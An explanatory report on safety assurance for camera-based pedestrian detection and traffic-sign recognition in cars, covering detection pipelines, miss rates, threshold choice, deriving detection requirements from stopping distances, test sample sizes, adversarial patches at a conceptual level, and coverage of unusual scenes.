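# Safety assurance of pedestrian detection and traffic-sign recognition in automated driving

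## How cars detect pedestrians and read signs, and how detection fails

Pedestrian detection finds people in sensor data and gives their position, usually as a box with a confidence score. Traffic-sign recognition finds signs in camera images and names their type. Both are common in cars on sale today. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of a windscreen camera for sign recognition in at least 13. Pedestrian detection triggers collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and driverless taxis need both pedestrian detection and sign recognition on every trip.

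In both pedestrian detection and traffic-sign recognition, the image is usually interpreted by a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on images in which people have marked each pedestrian or sign, rather than writing rules for recognising them. Training adjusts the numbers until the network's output matches the marks. Reviewers can test the network, but they cannot find its errors by reading through it, as they could with ordinary code. Safety assurance means showing, with tests and argument, that such a component is safe enough for a stated use.

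### From a camera frame to the brake

A forward-facing camera captures many images, or frames, per second. In the widely used YOLO family of detectors, the network divides each frame into a grid and predicts, for each cell, boxes that may contain an object. Every box has a class, such as pedestrian or stop sign, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. The network usually predicts several overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this for the boxes that remain. This step, called non-maximum suppression, can miss people in crowds because a deleted box may belong to a second person standing close to the first.

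A tracker then links boxes from frame to frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings of two well-known driving systems. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, starts a track after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. The open-source Autoware.AI starts a track after three and drops it after five. The tracker bridges short gaps in detection, but it takes several frames to start tracking a new object. At ten frames a second, four frames last 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h covers more than 4 metres.

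Tracking cannot bridge every long gap in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, where the tracker loses the object after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because glare or darkness that hides an object in one frame is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, fourteen misses in a row would be next to impossible.

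Many cars also combine the camera with radar, which measures distance and speed by radio waves, or with lidar, which measures distance by laser. This is called sensor fusion. One example is SMIRK, a small open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built for a simulated car and described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in under four seconds at their current motion, the software passes the latest camera frame to a YOLOv5 network, which classifies whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network rejects frames that do not resemble the training data, and a rule check rejects physically implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The software brakes only if the detection passes all these checks. Because SMIRK requires both radar and camera to detect the pedestrian, it brakes needlessly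 less often than it would with either sensor alone, but it does not brake for a pedestrian whom either one misses. A design that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian would miss fewer pedestrians but brake needlessly more often.

The chain for a traffic sign may end in a dashboard symbol or a change of speed. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that commercial systems in cars sold to the public commonly store a detected sign and its location until the car has passed the sign, however long that takes.

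The network's output for a frame (the model level) is distinct from what the whole car shows or does (the system level). Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed doctored stop signs on a real road and used the measured detection rates to simulate a car's behaviour. The YOLOv3 detector missed one sign 53% of the time on average over all distances, yet the simulated car never ran it. This was because the network still detected the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake. When the team redesigned such attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the simulated car did run stop signs.

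### The same miss in an assisted and a driverless car

Engineers grade automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the system drives everywhere. Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times. A driverless car, at level 4 or 5, has no driver to do this.

In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, a level 1 system, the risk from a detection error depends on whether the driver can correct it. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated braking for a pedestrian who isn't there as severe too, but barely controllable, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. Without a driver, the rating of a miss changes, though the network and its error rate stay the same. Similarly, if the dashboard omits a speed-limit sign, an attentive driver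 can still read it from the road, but a car that sets its own speed may drive too fast.

Designers can therefore tolerate more misses from a component when other systems also guard against a collision. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake for an automated car, with thresholds that keep false alarms rare. In simulated crossings, it acted in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing about 24%, and braked needlessly in 1.1% of the harmless trials. Those rates can be acceptable for a last resort behind a main system that should already have reacted, but they would be very hard to defend if the device were the only brake in a driverless car.

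### Counting hits, misses and false boxes

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose a drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the union 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A 20-pixel shift lowers it to 0.33. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) counts a pedestrian detection as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. Testers take the boxes in order of score, highest first, match each to the person it overlaps most, and count extra boxes on the same person as false positives. The box shifted by 20 pixels therefore produces two errors, a false positive and a missed pedestrian,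 although it might have been accurate enough for the car to brake properly.

If a detector finds 93 of the 100 pedestrians in a test set and adds 4 false boxes, its miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it fails to find, is 7%. Its recall, the share it finds, is 93%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 93 out of 97, or about 96%. If the set holds 50 images, the detector also makes 0.08 false positives per image. Testers count false positives per image because a percentage would require counting every place where the detector rightly drew no box, which is impossible.

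Each of these figures belongs to one confidence threshold. The table gives invented but plausible counts for the same detector at three settings.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False boxes | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 1 | 20% | 99% |
| Middle | 93 | 7 | 4 | 7% | 96% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 60 | 3% | 62% |

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across the whole range of thresholds in one number. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. The three rows alone give roughly 0.94. That number is the same whether the carmaker ships the setting that misses 20 pedestrians or the one that misses 3, so a high average precision cannot by itself support a safety claim.

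Averages can also hide which pedestrians a detector misses. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors and identified the pedestrians a car must not miss. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, these were people within 22 metres, the sum of the braking distance on a slippery road, the distance travelled during processing, the length from rear axle to bumper and a margin. Their test images contained 348 clearly visible pedestrians within that range. On the standard benchmark, which averages miss rates over several levels of false positives, one network design scored 9.1% and another 11.6%. For the nearby pedestrians, and counting only false boxes unrelated to any person, the rates were 1.6% and 1.9%, a difference well within the spread between training runs.

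### Moving the threshold

With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more people but also produces more false boxes. Some false boxes lead to phantom braking, in which the car brakes for something that is not there. Most do not, because a box must also persist over several frames and lie in the car's path to trigger braking.

How far to lower the threshold depends on what each error costs. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, put this as a short calculation. Let λ be the number of false alarms that one would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box holds a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

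p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

The software should keep boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real when λ = 1, or at least about 9% likely when λ = 10.

The number of false detections that comes with a fixed miss rate also changes with the scene. Taylor and colleagues took YOLOv8x, a detector trained on general photographs, and set its threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of road objects. At night the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Bringing night-time misses back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. A detector trained on night driving would probably do better, and the counts cover vehicles as well as people, so the figures are weak evidence about any car on sale. They do show that a threshold that meets a target miss rate in daylight may not meet it at night.

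A low threshold does not recover everyone either. Between 11 and 18% of objects in that study received no matching box at any usable score. Seven of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained still missed one of the 348 nearby pedestrians at a threshold of 0.01. At the settings that missed the fewest nearby people, even the best detector produced 0.48 ghost boxes per image.

A detector must reach a high enough confidence score while the car still has room to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports road trials with a real stop sign, in which the 25 mph test used a confidence threshold of 0.75 and a stopping distance of 19 metres. If the score first passed 0.75 at 15 metres, the detection would be correct but too late for the car to stop in time. In a 10 mph trial with a person partly covering the sign, confidence started high but dropped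 sharply as the car approached.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

The trained network that draws a box around a possible pedestrian also gives the box a confidence score. The score is high when the image contains patterns that appeared with the "person" label in training, which may differ from the patterns people use to recognize a person. A score of 0.95 does not mean that 95 of 100 such boxes contain a person.

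*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of why small changes to an image can fool a neural network. People recognise objects by what the paper calls robust features, such as clear edges and meaningful combinations of colour. Images also contain faint patterns that look like noise to a person but predict the label well. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so the network learns both kinds. A small change to the image can wipe out or reverse the faint patterns without a person noticing.

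In their main experiment, they altered images until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then gave each altered image that wrong label. To a person, the resulting labels look like nonsense. A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered images well, so the alterations must have contained features that really do correlate with cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) highlights a second result. After the team removed the brittle features from the training images, new networks resisted attack better but classified normal images less accurately, which means some of the fragility is a by-product of the accuracy that developers want.

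This account is not settled. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some brittle features are bound up with meaningful ones, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some successful alterations use no brittle features and instead exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network. The difference matters in practice because an attack on features that many networks learn has a good chance of working on a car whose software the attacker has never seen, while a blind spot in one network may not exist in another. This research mostly concerns networks that label whole images, so it explains why detectors in cars can fail this way but not how often they do.

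An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, placed on or near an object, that makes the network misread the scene. Attackers normally compute the pattern using a network they can inspect. A hiding attack makes a real sign or person go undetected, while an appearing attack makes the system detect one that is not there. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that, because of the sign memory in production cars, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, whereas an appearing attack needs to succeed only once.

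### Hazards with no broken part

Most difficult scenes involve no attacker. An unusual input is a rare or difficult scene that nobody created to deceive the system, such as a person in a costume or a sign half covered by snow. Whether a failure on such an input counts against the manufacturer depends partly on the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which the system should work, such as roads, speeds, light and weather. SMIRK's ODD covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

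*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) with a sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it, even if the sign appears in only a handful of training images and the network may fail to learn it. The manufacturer has made a claim only about the European sign, and the network does not itself reliably flag either one.

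A learned detector can cause harm even when every part works, because it does not perform well enough for the situation. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. The standard ISO 21448 addresses it, while traditional safety engineering looks for faults such as a dead sensor, a loose cable or a software error.

In 2020, the US road-safety agency NHTSA supervised track tests of how 11 cars of that model year, travelling at 40 km/h, responded to a pedestrian dummy. Hsu reports the results in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*. In daylight, cars 6 and 8 together gave a collision warning in 36 of 37 runs. At night, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting, they gave no warning in any of 22 runs. With high beams they warned in 10 of 30 runs, so the systems were still working. Three other cars warned in every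 low-beam run, which shows that detection was possible in those conditions. The owner's manual for car 8 listed darkness among the system's limits. Hsu's summary of the manual for car 6 mentions short pedestrians, luggage and severe weather, but not darkness.

A manufacturer has to set out such limits, and the reasons for accepting them, in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer starts from hazards of the whole car, derives requirements for each component, and cites tests showing that the component meets them. The argument holds only within the ODD and under its stated assumptions. Hodge and colleagues add that the safety case's owners must maintain it for as long as the system is in use, because roads and traffic change after testing.

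## Setting the required detection rate and the amount of testing

Judging whether a pedestrian detector is good enough requires a target detection rate, which depends on how fast the car travels, how hard it can brake, how often people get in its way and how many collisions are tolerable. Engineers start from the hazard, find the distance at which the car must react, convert the remaining distance into a number of camera frames and decide how many of those frames the detector may miss. This target also determines the amount of testing, because a lower tolerable miss rate takes more encounters with pedestrians to demonstrate.

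### From the hazard to a distance

To address the hazard of a car failing to stop for a person on a crossing, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, require that the vehicle "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". This requirement is on the whole vehicle and would apply equally to a car without a neural network. They then derive three requirements for the component that finds pedestrians in images from a stereo camera running at 30 frames a second. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must not miss any of them in more than 1 frame in 5, and it must place them within 50 cm of their true position.

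The team calculates that a car at 60 km/h can stop comfortably within 50 metres on a damp road, losing about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and cover only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow a sensible 1.5 seconds of travel before the brakes act, but the team does not state any such allowance. The 1-in-5 rule has a looser basis, which is that the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single frame, and that limited computing power may stop the network from finding every object in every frame. The 50 cm figure is the team's judgement of a sufficient margin.

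These numbers hold only under the team's assumptions that the car drives in the UK in daylight and that people cross only at the crossing. The software treats anyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, which is cautious and will cause some needless stops. The team did not set a requirement to limit those stops. The 50-metre requirement does not protect a person who steps out between parked cars.

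Gauerhof and colleagues also derived 14 requirements for the data. For example, each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that does, because looser labels would be too imprecise for checking a 50 cm tolerance. They then examined JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. It had no fog, no running pedestrians and no British pelican crossings, and most of the people in it were much closer than 50 metres.

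A detector trained on JAAD had a benchmark miss rate of 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. For fully visible people, the rate was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant people look smaller, so the detector was weakest at the distances where the requirement matters most. The team had no pipeline on which to test the 1-in-5 rule. The study shows how a derived requirement can reveal that a dataset is unsuitable, but it gives no example of a detector that meets the requirement.

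### From a distance to a number of frames

A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels 7 metres during a 0.5-second delay before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 14 metres, so the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible to the camera at 40 metres, the car has 19 metres in which to detect the person and still stop in time, which is 1.4 seconds, or 13 frames at ten frames a second.

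The margin shrinks quickly when conditions change. The table keeps the 40-metre range and the half-second delay.

| Speed | Deceleration | Distance to stop | Time left to detect | Whole frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 21 m | 1.4 s | 13 |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² (slippery road) | 31 m | 0.6 s | 6 |
| 60 km/h | 7 m/s² | 28 m | 0.7 s | 7 |
| 70 km/h | 7 m/s² | 37 m | 0.2 s | 1 |

At 70 km/h the detector has only one frame in which to detect the pedestrian, and no realistic miss rate would make that safe. The car has to drive more slowly or detect pedestrians from further away. A single detection range for all conditions is therefore a poor requirement. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends specifying a range for each driving scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. It also recommends that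 the specification list the factors that affect how visible a pedestrian is, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden.

### From a collision target to a miss rate

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) base the acceptable collision rate on human drivers, who by the paper's figures have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours. They ask an automated car to do 10 to 100 times better, which means at least a million hours between collisions. In their model, the collision rate is the rate of perception errors multiplied by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The model counts only errors that change the car's braking decision.

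Oboril and colleagues conclude from recorded traffic on German motorways that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ to reach a million hours. Their calculation covers only cars following other cars, so it gives no figure for pedestrians. It also treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. This assumption is doubtful for a pedestrian on a dark, wet road, where the conditions that make detection harder also lengthen the stopping distance.

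The same reasoning can give a target per encounter. As an invented example, suppose a driverless car in a city has to brake for someone in its path once every 100 hours, and every failure to brake causes a severe collision. The car has 10,000 of these encounters in a million hours, so a target of one severe collision per million hours allows one failure in 10,000 encounters. The detector gets only part of that allowance, since brakes and planning software can fail too. A second sensor that caught nine in ten of the pedestrians the camera missed would allow the camera ten times as many misses, but only if darkness or rain did not make both sensors fail together.

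The remaining step is to convert a failure rate per encounter into a miss rate per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft system that reads No Entry signs at an airport and warns the crew. The crew also look out for these signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system, assumes two signs per flight, and arrives at 2 missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

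The network has 12 images in which to find the sign. This window comes from a taxiing speed of 30 knots (56 km/h), a pilot reaction time of three seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and a detection range of 85 metres. The software confirms a sign when at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so it fails when 7 or more are misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

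P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses one image in ten thus appears to satisfy a far stricter target, because it gets a dozen tries.

This derivation is more explicit than the one for the British crossing, since anyone can change an input and recompute the result. But it leaves out false alarms and deliberate attacks, and its last step depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

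### Why neighbouring frames fail together

If the misses of a car detector with a 7% miss rate were independent, the chance of missing the car in all 13 frames in the first row of the table would be 0.07¹³, or about one in a million billion. Under that assumption, the detector would be safe enough for any practical purpose.

Part of the error is assuming that a single detection is enough. A tracker like Apollo's needs four detections in a row. Even if misses are independent, the chance of never getting four in a row within 13 frames is about 1 in 250, which is 40 times the 1-in-10,000 target.

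Dependence between frames also makes a detector more likely to miss a pedestrian in every frame. Suppose a detector misses 6% of frames in 99 encounters out of 100, and all 13 frames in the remaining one, where the pedestrian wears dark clothes on an unlit road. Its average miss rate is still about 7%, so a tester who reports only the average per frame cannot tell this detector from one whose misses are scattered at random.

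Failures can also cluster for reasons other than darkness. A parked van may hide a person until the last moment, and a printed patch stays in place. In the NHTSA track tests that Hsu reports, failures clustered by the dummy's movement as well as by lighting. In daylight, Car 4 warned in all six runs in which the dummy stood or walked ahead of it, and in none of the six in which the dummy crossed. By Hsu's statistical test, a split this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of 0.002. Each condition had only a few runs, and the tests recorded warnings by the whole car rather than detections per frame. They show that failures cluster, but not how often this would matter on the road.

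Pai accepts that consecutive images are not independent, but replies that the formula serves only to set requirements, which testers must then check on real image sequences. This works for the overall limit of 2 failures per 10,000 taxi operations if testers measure failures over whole approaches, but it does not work for the limit per image. A network that missed every image in one approach out of ten, and none in the others, would meet the per-image limit of 0.1 but fail 500 times as often as the overall limit allows.

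Even a short gap in detection can cause harm. In the highway-following runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at ten frames a second), and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The experiment tested lidar detection of vehicles, so its percentages do not apply to camera detection of pedestrians.

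A requirement should therefore limit consecutive misses as well as the average miss rate. The 1-in-5 rule of Gauerhof and colleagues is ambiguous on this point. If it applies to every group of five consecutive frames, the detector may never miss two in a row. If it applies to a whole three-second approach of 90 frames, the detector may miss 18 in a row, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 10 metres.

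In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) address this by defining the hazard as a sequence of errors in a particular driving situation. They object that the crossing study, though compelling as an illustration, offers no general way to connect a requirement on the car with one on the detector. Their template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among hazardous situations, such as waiting to turn left across traffic. For each situation, engineers work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash. They then estimate how often those sequences occur under each condition that affects perception, and how common that condition is. Failures in the dark, for example, are counted separately, but failures under a condition that nobody thought to list are still hidden in the average.

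### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a detector fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, and testers run *n* independent encounters. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% and they still see none, they can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is lower than *p*. Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when *p* is small. A claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100 encounters needs about 300 encounters without a failure, and a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If one failure occurs during the test, the second figure rises to about 47,000.

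In the track tests, Car 8 gave a warning in all 18 daytime runs. By the formula, even this perfect score supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15%, and only for the conditions on that track.

Testers have to count encounters rather than frames. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames are only 50 minutes of video, which may show just a few dozen different pedestrians in one kind of weather. Pai calculates that 26,393 test images are enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a larger error. This calculation also assumes independent samples. To confirm the limit of 2 failures per 10,000 taxi operations directly, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a failure.

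On public roads, such encounters accumulate slowly. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours, as in the invented example, 30,000 encounters take 3 million hours, or more than three years for 100 cars driving nonstop. Testers can stage encounters on a track or in simulation instead, but they must show that the staged mix resembles real traffic or make a separate claim for each condition. Separate claims for ten conditions, each with a limit of 1 miss in 10,000, need 300,000 encounters in total. A manufacturer could accept a looser limit for a rare condition. If unlit roads account for 1% of encounters, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 there adds only 1 in 100,000 to the overall miss rate, but people who walk on those roads face ten times the risk.

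*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to miles driven. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

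The figure of 275 million miles is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and that an 80% chance of demonstrating a real 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion. Less severe events are far easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would show a crash rate no higher than that of human drivers, who have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

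The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. It also takes the human fatality rate as fixed and exactly known, although Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point, from a mailing list on system safety, that the argument also assumes neither the system nor the way it is used changes. A software update or a move to another city breaks that assumption. Another message in the thread, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but defends the calculation because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. Its main objection is that Kalra and Paddock count only the miles. No manufacturer puts a car on the road without earlier evidence of its safety, so it would be fairer to ask how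 much the driving adds to that evidence.

This objection is sound, and it is a reason to test components as well as whole cars. The amount of testing required is still large, though. Earlier evidence can reduce the miles only to the extent that it is convincing, and for a neural network, much of that evidence consists of tests subject to the same formula.

### Random samples and deliberate attacks

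All these formulas describe encounters drawn at random from traffic. Pai defines the probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, so an input that never occurs in ordinary traffic adds nothing to the sum, even if the network fails on it every time. A detector could therefore pass 30,000 random encounters without a miss and still overlook anyone who carries a particular printed pattern.

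Testers cannot fix this by estimating how common attacks are and adding them to the mix. An attacker chooses the place and time, and can try many patterns beforehand and use the one that works. The same print may work against every car that runs the same network, and attacks may go from unknown to frequent within days of someone publishing a successful design. Pai leaves robustness to future work and suggests giving it a share of the permitted error, perhaps measured by how often abnormal inputs occur. That could work for scratched lenses, which occur at a stable rate, but it is poorly suited to attacks. Gauerhof and colleagues did not test their detector against attacks either, and gave this as one reason for marking a data requirement as unmet.

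A requirement for attacks must specify the attacker's limits, such as the size of a patch, where it can go and how much the attacker knows about the network. Testers then search for the most damaging input within those limits. A failed search doesn't provide a confidence level like the 95% above, because a more skilled team might have succeeded. Once testers have a pattern, they can still use sampling to measure how reliably that one pattern works, by repeating the vehicle's approach under varied conditions.

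### When requirements fall behind the car

The derivations so far assume that a team writes its requirements down and keeps them current. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry and its suppliers, between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that a team puts off correcting.

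They conclude from the interviews that accuracy thresholds and limits on uncertainty are often not updated when developers retrain a network or change an algorithm, so the written specification no longer matches what the system does. Updates arrive faster than teams can verify them, and untested behaviour accumulates. New functions, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, bring expectations about timing and confidence that may never enter the specification, leaving testers with no criterion for a pass or a failure.

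A new camera causes similar trouble because it changes the resolution, range or field of view on which earlier requirements depended, and engineers may not update every design and test document to match. One engineering manager said that tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, now come in versions fine-tuned for each country, which leaves manufacturers with several sets of requirements to maintain.

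Saeeda and Abraham cannot establish from sixteen interviews how common these problems are, and they did not measure whether the problems led to missed pedestrians or crashes. Their labels for the kinds of debt are also partly their interpretation of what interviewees said. Still, an outdated figure could matter in the stopping-distance example. If a software update adds 0.2 seconds of processing, the detector loses 2 of its 13 frames, and a car that cannot stop in time will still meet a specification that assumes 13.

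## Testing in unusual scenes: darkness, weather, clothing and rare road users

A random sample of 30,000 encounters with pedestrians would contain few people in costumes, few people in falling snow, and perhaps nobody in a costume in falling snow. Testers therefore add unusual scenes. The scenes they choose limit which failures they can find, so an assessor has to judge the list of scenes as well as the results.

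Testers can find unusual scenes to test in the ODD, in crash records and in gaps in the training data, such as the fog and running pedestrians missing from JAAD. Crash records mostly reflect the mistakes of human drivers, so they can miss cases where an automated car fails to detect a pedestrian whom any driver would notice.

### Levels of corner cases

Engineers call a rare or difficult situation a corner case. A common scheme sorts corner cases into five levels by where the oddity lies, from single pixels up to a sequence of events. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) compares these levels with its own classification, shown in the last column of the table. The examples are illustrative.

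| Level | What is unusual | Pedestrian | Sign | New classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Glare washes out a person's upper body | A water drop on the lens covers a digit | Co-variate |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene, for a long stretch | Fog throughout a drive | Signs in another country use a different background colour | Co-variate |
| Object | A kind of thing absent from training | A person in a full-body costume | A sign type missing from the training set | Semantic |
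| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | People walking on a motorway | A stop sign lying on a truck bed | Semantic, for some networks |
| Scenario | A sequence over time | A child runs out from behind a van | A road worker turns a sign from "slow" to "stop" | Partly outside perception |

A team can use the scheme to see that it has tested ten kinds of fog but no strange objects. Schmidt and colleagues object that the scheme reflects what people find odd, while which scenes a network handles badly depends on its training data. One published version lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW's and Daimler's level 3 systems, which drive without constant supervision in limited conditions, work only in traffic jams.

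They define a corner case by its probability under the training data. If *x* is the image and *y* its correct label, the pair is a corner case when

P(x, y) ≈ 0

A semantic corner case has a label that training did not cover, usually for one object in an otherwise familiar image. In a co-variate corner case, the label is familiar but the image as a whole is not, such as an image of a pedestrian in fog for a network trained in clear weather. People on a motorway are a corner case only for a network that has learned to associate pedestrians with pavements. A child hidden behind a van may not be a corner case, because the training data may contain many such children. The difficulty is that the camera cannot see the child yet, so the car should slow down.

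Under this definition, a team can remove a corner case by adding examples of it to the training data. This is useful to developers but a poor basis for a safety claim, because a network can still miss people of a kind it has often seen. The definition also sets no cut-off for "close to zero". Since every individual photograph is extremely improbable, software has to estimate how close a new image is to the training images, which outside assessors often cannot access. For assessors without that access, the older levels remain a more practical checklist than the new definition, which is more useful to the team that holds the data.

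### From a list to a grid

Situation coverage arranges the scenes in a grid. The tester picks the factors that matter, divides each into a few values and treats every combination as a cell to test. A small grid for pedestrian detection might use these:

- light: daylight, dusk, street-lit night, unlit night
- weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- clothing: light, dark, reflective strips, long coat, costume
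- distance: 15, 30 or 45 metres

That makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 240 cells. One encounter in each would give full coverage but very little statistical support. By the zero-failure formula from the previous section, a single success shows only that the miss rate in that cell is below 95%. Showing that every cell has fewer than 1 miss in 100 takes about 300 encounters per cell, or 72,000 in all.

A tester who cannot test every combination can cover every pair of values instead. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to include every type of clothing in every light, every weather at every distance, and all the other pairs. A failure that needs three conditions at once, such as reflective strips on an unlit road in rain, can still go undetected.

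In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the camera itself. They sort the causes of a degraded image into five groups and give each cause two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, may be negligible, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The group for wear and handling has 108 combinations, after removing those that contradict known dependencies from an initial 144. The other four groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24.

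Each cell then becomes a condition on a requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues attach a stated set of camera conditions to the British crossing requirement, so a tester can report that the detector meets the requirement with a clean lens and fails it with a scratched one. Their position paper contains no test results, and its expert judgements are illustrative. Combining the five grids would give about 80 million cells, even without clothing or distance, and the team leaves the choice of the most important ones to future work.

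Filling every cell of a grid also doesn't test factors that nobody listed. The 240-cell grid has no factor for movement. If a tester always left the dummy standing still, a car like Car 4 in Hsu's track tests could pass in every daylight cell, even though Car 4 gave no warning when the dummy crossed. Shahbeigi and colleagues' own list omits reflections that produce ghost objects in the image. It includes malicious attacks, but only as present or absent, which doesn't replace a search for the most damaging pattern.

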